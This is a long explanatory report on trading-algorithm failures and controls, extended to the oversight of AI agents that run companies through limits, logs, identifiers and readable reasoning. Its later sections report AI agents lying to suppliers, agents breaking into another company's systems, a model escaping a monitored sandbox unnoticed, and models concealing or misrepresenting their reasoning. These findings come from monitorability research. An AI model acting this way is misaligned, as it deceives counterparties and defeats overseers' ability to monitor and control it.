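In securities trading, the law requires firms to test a trading program before using it and to limit what it can do afterwards. In most other markets, requiring companies to test pricing programs before use is still only a proposal. Securities regulators rely heavily on hard limits, which work even if nobody knows why a program places an order. For example, a check that rejects every order above $1 million uses only the size of the order.

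### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

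The fault was in a router, a program that split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop when the parent order was complete.

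In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, orders with the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not relay this to the router.

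The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares short. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight's staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused Power Peg to run on those as well.

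Knight had several chances to prevent the loss or reduce it:

| Moment | What happened | Control that could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter | A retest of Power Peg |
| Late July 2012 | The technician missed a server | A check by a second technician |
| 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Staff overlooked 97 emails | Error messages linked to live monitoring |
| After 9:30 a.m. | The router sent too many orders | An automatic comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
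| About a second later | Unwanted positions passed $2 million | An account limit that blocked further orders |
| The rest of the 45 minutes | Staff attempted repairs while the router kept trading | Written guidance on when to disconnect it |

Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted trades, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Staff had to remember the limit because their monitoring screen didn't display it. The screen also sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect almost immediately.

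Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too.

### What the American and European rules require

Knight's failure violated the market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Before orders reach the market, the broker's controls must reject any that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, any with an unreasonable price or size, and any that appear to be duplicates. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits, so a customer whose program reaches a limit can't raise it. Every year the broker must review the controls,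 and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure, that said only that Knight had "processes" for complying. The SEC considered this wording both a drafting error and a violation. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was 38 times as large and probably gave other brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls.

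*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets the European Union's rules for trading algorithms from development to shutdown. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must record who made and who approved each material change. Before launch, the firm must limit how many securities the algorithm trades, on how many markets, and in what amounts.

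Once the algorithm is running, the firm must automatically block orders with unusual prices or sizes and cap the number of messages it sends to an exchange. After a strategy repeats a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both watch the trading live, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". Every year, the firm must assess its compliance and test whether its systems can handle twice their busiest trading of the previous six months.

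Exchanges have to intervene when a problem extends beyond one firm. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), European trading venues must have mechanisms to manage volatility and arrangements for suspending a member's access. American exchanges halt trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020. They can do this without finding out whose software is selling, or whether software caused the fall.

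### One order and three limits

Suppose a fund's program tries to buy 40,000 shares at $50 each, a $2 million order. The fund has $5 million of credit left, but its broker allows no more than $1 million per order.

1. The broker's system compares the price with the market. The share is trading at $49.80, so the price is reasonable and the order passes.
2. The system checks the size and rejects the order, because $2 million is above the limit. It makes no difference that the fund has enough credit.
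3. The program can't get round this by sending two orders of $1 million. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), says that traders should not be able to escape a block by slicing up the order.
4. The fund asks for an exception. Under the European rules, the risk team must verify the request and a designated person must authorise it for this trade only.
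5. The program now buys the shares through 20 child orders of $100,000. The system deducts each one from the fund's credit as soon as it leaves, without waiting for the trade to go through, and $3 million of credit remains at the end.

If the program had the same fault as Knight's router, it would keep sending child orders after the twentieth. The three limits would then have very different effects:

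| Limit | When it stops the program | Total bought |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million per order | Never | Unlimited |
| $5 million of credit | After 50 child orders | $5 million |
| Running total compared with the approved order | After 20 child orders | $2 million |

Each child order is only a tenth of the permitted size, so the limit on single orders can't stop a loop that keeps sending them. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the running total as well. The credit limit also stops the loop, but only after the program has bought two and a half times what the fund wanted.

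### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

In the best-documented later failure, on 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the figure into the quantity field, creating an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the system displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up with room for 18 lines. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden, without having to scroll down.

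Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up then displayed the value of the remainder, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trading algorithm's own controls blocked another $7 billion, and the algorithm started to sell the rest in small portions. Further controls suspended orders worth $163 billion during the sale. After 14 minutes the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4 per cent. Citigroup lost $48 million.

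Automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94 per cent of the order by value. The human checks did much worse. One monitoring team, covering for colleagues on leave, failed to escalate 284 alerts. Another team's system filtered out all but eight alerts, and the team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The automatic controls still had an obvious gap, as the London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket of shares. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. London had a limit of $2 billion per stock, but the average order in the basket was below it, at about $1.3 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's banking supervisor, reports that Citigroup later cut the per-stock limit to $250 million. The supervisor had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since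 2018. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England.

Limits on single actions can be dangerous if the actions only make sense together. The Prudential Regulation Authority also describes a case in which such a limit contributed to a loss. In May 2018 a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and got the first part, for 2 million shares, to the exchange in time. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

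### How well firms apply the limits

Outsiders cannot calculate how often these controls work, because regulators publish the failures but most blocked orders remain private. Supervisors' reviews provide some evidence. The FCA examined ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) and found adequate pre-trade checks at all of them. But some firms had outdated policies, unsophisticated testing or no clear owner for a control, and some compliance staff did not understand the controls well. The FCA later disclosed that it had required two firms to formally attest to their progress (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

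ESMA reached a less favourable conclusion after a European review in 2024. Most firms had pre-trade checks, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust". In a 2026 briefing, ESMA asks firms to count how often each control is triggered. If firms published those figures, outsiders could at least see which limits had never been triggered.

### What supervisors say about AI in trading

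ESMA's briefing describes firms that use AI to generate trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often without human intervention. Limits on orders can stay in place whatever produced the signal, but ESMA wants firms to consider the full range of possible signals when setting those limits. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

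FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, added a section on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA advises that firms using AI agents may need to track what the agents do and restrict which systems they can reach.

The Bank of England is more worried about many agents doing the same thing. In April 2026 it told Parliament that it was simulating AI risks, focusing on herding, in which traders all buy or sell together (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said it was probably unrealistic to rely on a human to approve everything an agent does, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. The OECD's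 *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) reports that the Bank is also researching stop switches for AI.

Breeden's doubt about human approval fits the Citigroup case, in which a trader approved a $196 billion sale by clicking "OK". But someone, or something, must also decide when to use a stop switch. Knight could have disconnected its router at any time, but its staff spent 45 minutes looking for the fault instead.

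### Limits for a company that does more than trade

Ana's lamp company could use some of the same limits as a trading desk. As with an A-corp's keys, a limit on order size would stop her AI agent from buying 40,000 lamps by mistake. Her bank could enforce a daily spending cap that the agent can't change, much as a broker controls its customers' limits. Spending permissions for AI agents apply the same idea.

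Limits work well in trading partly because every order has the same few parts, such as a security, a quantity and a price. A contract's cost, by contrast, can be hidden in its wording. The agent could sign a delivery contract that costs $2,000 a month, well within its limit, but includes a $500,000 penalty for cancelling early. A spending cap would not block the penalty until the company had to pay it. In hiring, a cap can limit the wage, but no cap would have made Luna tell job applicants that it was an AI. Similarly, a $50 advertisement could stay within a spending cap and still falsely claim that a battery is fireproof.

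Ana could make such acts more like orders by letting the agent sign only standard contracts, with a permitted range for each blank. Anything else would go to a person. This would prevent the hidden penalty, but the agent would lose good deals with suppliers who insisted on their own terms. A person who received too many requests might also start approving them without checking.

Stopping a company is also harder than stopping a trading program. A stop switch cancels unfilled orders, but Citigroup still had to deal with the $1.4 billion of shares it had sold. If Ana switches off her agent, the company still has staff to pay, lamps in transit and customers waiting for refunds. Delaware's draft law would make applicants swear that they can terminate the agent. The European trading rules go further and require a firm to plan how to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market and how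 to manage whatever the algorithm leaves behind.

Those rules also require a firm to employ enough staff who understand its algorithms, and to have particular employees authorise, monitor and restart them. Regulators with long experience of autonomous economic software have therefore not accepted hard limits as a substitute for responsible humans, even though the humans at Knight and Citigroup performed badly. An Argentine automated company, which by definition needs no staff for its ordinary operation, could hardly comply with such rules.

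Trading firms also have a selfish reason to limit their software, because they usually lose money when it goes wrong. An AI-run company has less reason to limit acts that mainly harm others, such as selling a cheap battery that might catch fire, so someone else may have to set those limits.

Even a well-chosen limit can fail to prevent harm that builds up gradually. If Ana's pricing program may raise a price by no more than 1 per cent at a time but does so forty times in a day, a $40 lamp could cost nearly $60 by the evening. A daily limit would prevent this, just as a running total stops a faulty router, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

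Harm that builds up across companies is harder to limit. If 200 funds each sell $5 million of the same share, every fund may be within its limit while together they sell $1 billion. An exchange can see all the orders and halt trading, but most markets have nothing comparable. If 200 AI-run companies each rented one warehouse near a city and left it empty, no company's spending cap would reveal the resulting shortage. A regulator could set a combined limit for companies under common control, but it would first have to identify them.

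## Records, identifiers and readable reasoning for AI managers

When a limit fails to stop a harmful decision, someone has to work out who made the decision and why. This should be easier if the manager is software, which can record everything it reads and does. Kolt (2025) suggests in *Governing AI Agents* that this makes AI agents more transparent than human agents in some ways, although outsiders still see little of what the AI agents do. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act, so an investigator may have what looks like a transcript of the decision.

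### One purchase and six records

Suppose the AI agent running Ana's lamp company needs 5,000 batteries. One supplier charges $15,000, and another charges $20,000 for better ones. Ana lets the agent spend up to $18,000 per order without asking her. The agent buys the cheaper batteries, and a few months later one of them burns down a customer's garage. The company's files contained a report showing that this type of battery had failed a safety test.

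| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's permission and spending cap | The agent could order batteries for up to $18,000 | Whether Ana would have accepted these batteries |
| The agent's identifier | An agent belonging to Ana's company placed the order | Which instructions it was following, and whether an intruder had given them |
| The supplier's check | The order was within the permission | Whether the batteries were suitable |
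| Activity log | The agent opened the test report at 10:02 and ordered at 10:40 | Whether the report affected its choice, and whether the log is complete |
| Written reasoning | The agent wrote that it chose on price and delivery time | Whether those were the real reasons |
| Payment record | The supplier received $15,000 | Whether it delivered what it had promised |

The permission, the identifier, the supplier's check and the payment record would settle most arguments about whether the company owed the supplier $15,000. They would hardly help the customer, who wants to know whether the agent ignored a warning. Only the log and the written reasoning are evidence of that. Delaware's draft law requires signed records and presumes that an agent knows what is in its files, so the log entry might be enough to prove that the agent knew about the warning.

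### Identifying the agent and its owner

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) examines three ways to make agents easier to observe: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier would show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. It would also cover an agent's use of outside services, such as a supplier's ordering system, which a watermark on a text or image would not. An identifier could have shown job applicants at Andon Market that Luna was an AI.

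An investigator looking for a responsible human would also need a register that links identifiers to people. According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre want a national register that gives each agent an ID, like a licence plate, connecting it to a human supervisor. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed registering agents in tiers, modelled on corporate law. An A-corp's digital keys would similarly link it to its owner.

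These registers are still only proposals. The closest legal equivalent is the EU's register of high-risk AI systems, and the duty to use it seems to be among the rules postponed to December 2027. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the EU register doesn't connect an entry to what the system later does, and that it probably leaves out most agents. An agent that screens job applicants would have to be registered, but not one that buys batteries.

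A licence plate works partly because a car stays the same car, but an AI agent's model and instructions may change. To be useful after the fire, the agent's identifier would have to lead to the model version and instructions in use at 10:40 that day, as well as to Ana.

### Proving permission to pay

Payment permissions are closer to everyday use. The best-documented proposal is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed because existing payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy". AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies two linked records, called mandates, with a receipt for each. If Ana's company used it, the battery order would go roughly like this:

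1. Ana authorises the agent in advance to buy batteries for up to $18,000 per order.
2. A Checkout Mandate fixes what the agent is buying, which is 5,000 batteries at $3 each.
3. A Payment Mandate authorises a payment of $15,000 for that checkout and no other.
4. The supplier and the payment companies each carry out the checks that the protocol assigns to them.
5. If a dispute follows, the parties can use the mandates as evidence.

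If the supplier took $17,000, Ana could show that the mandate was for $15,000. But AP2 is also supposed to help a merchant tell whether a request reflects what the user really wanted, which is much harder. The battery order complied with Ana's instruction, yet she would not have wanted batteries that had failed a safety test. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) makes the same point about a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000, which approves a budget but not every choice. The open standard it describes records the terms an agent accepts and pauses riskier choices until a person approves them. The standard might have caught a $500,000 cancellation penalty hidden in a delivery contract, if the software recognised the clause as risky.

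Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops replacements for passwords. The version released at the same time allows payments when no human is present. But the shared standard was unfinished in April 2026, and FIDO's payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, had yet to review AP2 and a similar framework from Mastercard (PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*). In October EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, was still developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what a consumer had authorised (PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026)).

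Companies are going ahead before this work is finished. Mastercard and the blockchain company Alchemy announced a payment option for agents that would roll out in mid-September, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026). Many protocols compete, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) expects no single winner. This matters because a supplier can't check a permission if its system can't read the format. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their protocols work together, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026).

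### Logs that nobody has time to read

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines an activity log as a record of all an agent's inputs and outputs. It recommends storing the time, the model's identifier and an anonymised user identifier with each entry, and keeping a separate log for each component of the system. In the battery case, separate logs could show whether the agent that placed the order had read the test report itself or relied on another agent's summary, which might have left out the failure.

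Software companies already have the technology to log what their programs do, but the volume of records is an obstacle. Kolt cites a suggestion that agents may eventually write thousands of words per action. If Ana's agent takes 300 actions a day and writes 2,000 words about each, it produces 219 million words a year, enough to keep about eight people reading full time.

After a fire, an investigator can search for the battery order and ignore nearly everything else. Wrongdoing that nobody has complained about is much harder to find. If five of the agent's 109,500 actions in a year were lies to suppliers, an auditor who read 1,000 actions at random would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding even one. A monitoring program could check every action, but if it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest ones, someone would have to sort through about 1,100 false alarms.

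A narrower check would work better. The auditor could have a program compare every price the agent claimed to be paying with the price on the invoice. That would have caught Claude Opus 5.5's lies to suppliers in the simulated vending business without anyone interpreting its reasoning. But someone must think of each check in advance.

An auditor also has to know that the company hasn't altered the log. The company could deposit a hash of each day's log with an outsider, which would expose later changes but not entries missing from the start. An auditor can compare the log with suppliers' and banks' own copies of emails and payment records, but nobody outside the company has a record of which internal files the agent opened.

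A complete log also contains customers' addresses, job interviews and suppliers' confidential prices. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends redacting sensitive details from incident reports and giving investigators fuller versions. *Law at the Speed of AI* would let only the relevant parties see the detailed records. Both proposals resemble the European court's approach to credit agencies' trade secrets. Deleting logs early would also protect privacy, but investigators may need them months later, as with the battery fire, which happened months after the purchase. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests a default storage period that developers could extend for an investigation, and longer periods for riskier uses.

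Outside review of agents' reasoning has begun at AI developers but not at the companies that use their models. In a pilot in early 2026, several developers gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to internal models and their unedited reasoning, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

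Researchers call a model's written reasoning its chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways it can be unfaithful. The agent may have chosen the $3 batteries immediately and written the reasons afterward. Or writing may have given it time to work out an answer, but the words don't describe that work. Or the wording may carry information that a human reader can't see.

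Experiments have shown for years that models' explanations leave out things that influenced their answers. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but explained their choices by the questions' content and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

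Those models are now old, and the newer evidence is mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's own audits still consistently find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. In a more favourable study, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 leading models and found that the models' explanations of their own behaviour help to predict what they do. No single test detects all three kinds of failure, and no leading developer publishes results for a full set of tests.

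Written reasoning can still be valuable. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said its program for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had recommended such monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describing it as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile.

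For Ana's customer, the agent's reasoning is better evidence of guilt than of innocence. If the agent had written that the batteries failed the test but would save $5,000, a court could fairly conclude that the agent had considered the failure. Reasoning that mentions only price and delivery, as the agent's did, proves very little, because models often omit what influenced them.

Ana may not have the reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. A company could therefore log everything the developer sent and still lack a full account of why its manager chose the batteries.

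### Models that write less of it down

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. In December 2026 it reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

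One of AISI's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Choosing between two batteries probably takes less thought than these problems, so a model like this might not need to write down any reasoning about the choice.

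Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test didn't measure how often models do this without being told, and AISI had no figures for ordinary use.

Another test is relevant to companies that log only actions. AISI told models to try to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers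 monitoring useful.

The decline is partly a side effect of making models better. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two indirect measures of how easy a model is to monitor: how much it can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that became better at predicting text during initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, could increase control over the writing. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

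In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By September it had reported that GPT-6 Astra could control its reasoning substantially better than its predecessors could. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI reported this change but still released the model.

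Training may also reverse some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) took three models whose reasoning had been made harder to monitor and rewarded them for writing reasoning that was informative about their answers. Monitoring improved for all three. It is unclear whether the method would work as well on a commercial model that also has to be fast and cheap.

### Whether the law should require readable reasoning

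Hoel and Aguirre would ban AI reasoning that people can't read. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make the related argument in *Suspicious Minds* that AI should not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. The case for such a rule is strong for companies, because courts often need to know what a manager knew and intended.

The ban would be hard to write. Every language model does some computation before it produces each word, and nobody can read that computation as text, so a literal ban would cover every model. A legislature could instead limit how hard a problem a model may solve without writing out its reasoning, perhaps using a measure like AISI's. A ten-minute limit would have excluded GPT-6 Astra. But if better text prediction increases this ability, as Wang and colleagues found, the limit would also restrict models that are simply more capable.

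Developers have other objections. The original reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out, and competitors could use it to train their own models. Reasoning without text could also be faster and cheaper, so a country that banned it might put its own companies at a disadvantage.

A rule that penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning could make misconduct harder to detect. Davies and Bearman warn that training a model to avoid certain content in its reasoning may teach it to hide bad intentions instead of giving them up. If regulators fined a developer whenever a model wrote about cheating a supplier, the developer would have a reason to train the model not to write about it, and the model might still cheat. A rule would do less damage if it protected investigators' access to the reasoning and punished only what the model did.

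Davies and Bearman propose disclosure instead of a ban. Developers would give qualified outsiders access to original reasoning and relevant details of the model's design. They would also publish how readable the reasoning is on a scale from 0 to 4, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour their monitors miss, and how much better those monitors do when they can read the reasoning than when they see only actions. For each of these points, at least one of the three leading American developers already reports something, but none covers them all. Disclosure would be much easier to adopt than a ban, though the release of GPT-6 Astra suggests that bad publicity alone may not change what developers sell.

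### Repeating the decision

An investigator doesn't have to rely on what the agent wrote. With the complete log and the same model, she could run the battery decision again many times and change one fact at a time, much as a counterfactual explanation does for a refused loan. In this invented example, she runs each version 100 times:

| What the investigator changes | Times the agent buys the $3 batteries |
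|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 |
| Removes the failed safety test | 92 |
| Raises Ana's spending cap to $25,000 | 25 |

The failed test made almost no difference to the agent's choice. The agent apparently bought the cheap, dangerous batteries mainly because the better ones cost more than Ana's safety limit let it spend without asking her. This reason appears nowhere in its written reasoning.

Such an experiment shows what the model tends to do, but it can't establish what happened at 10:40 on the day of the order. The model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The investigator also needs the exact version that placed the order. If the developer withdrew that version after a year, the company could not repeat the decision, even if it kept its logs for ten years.
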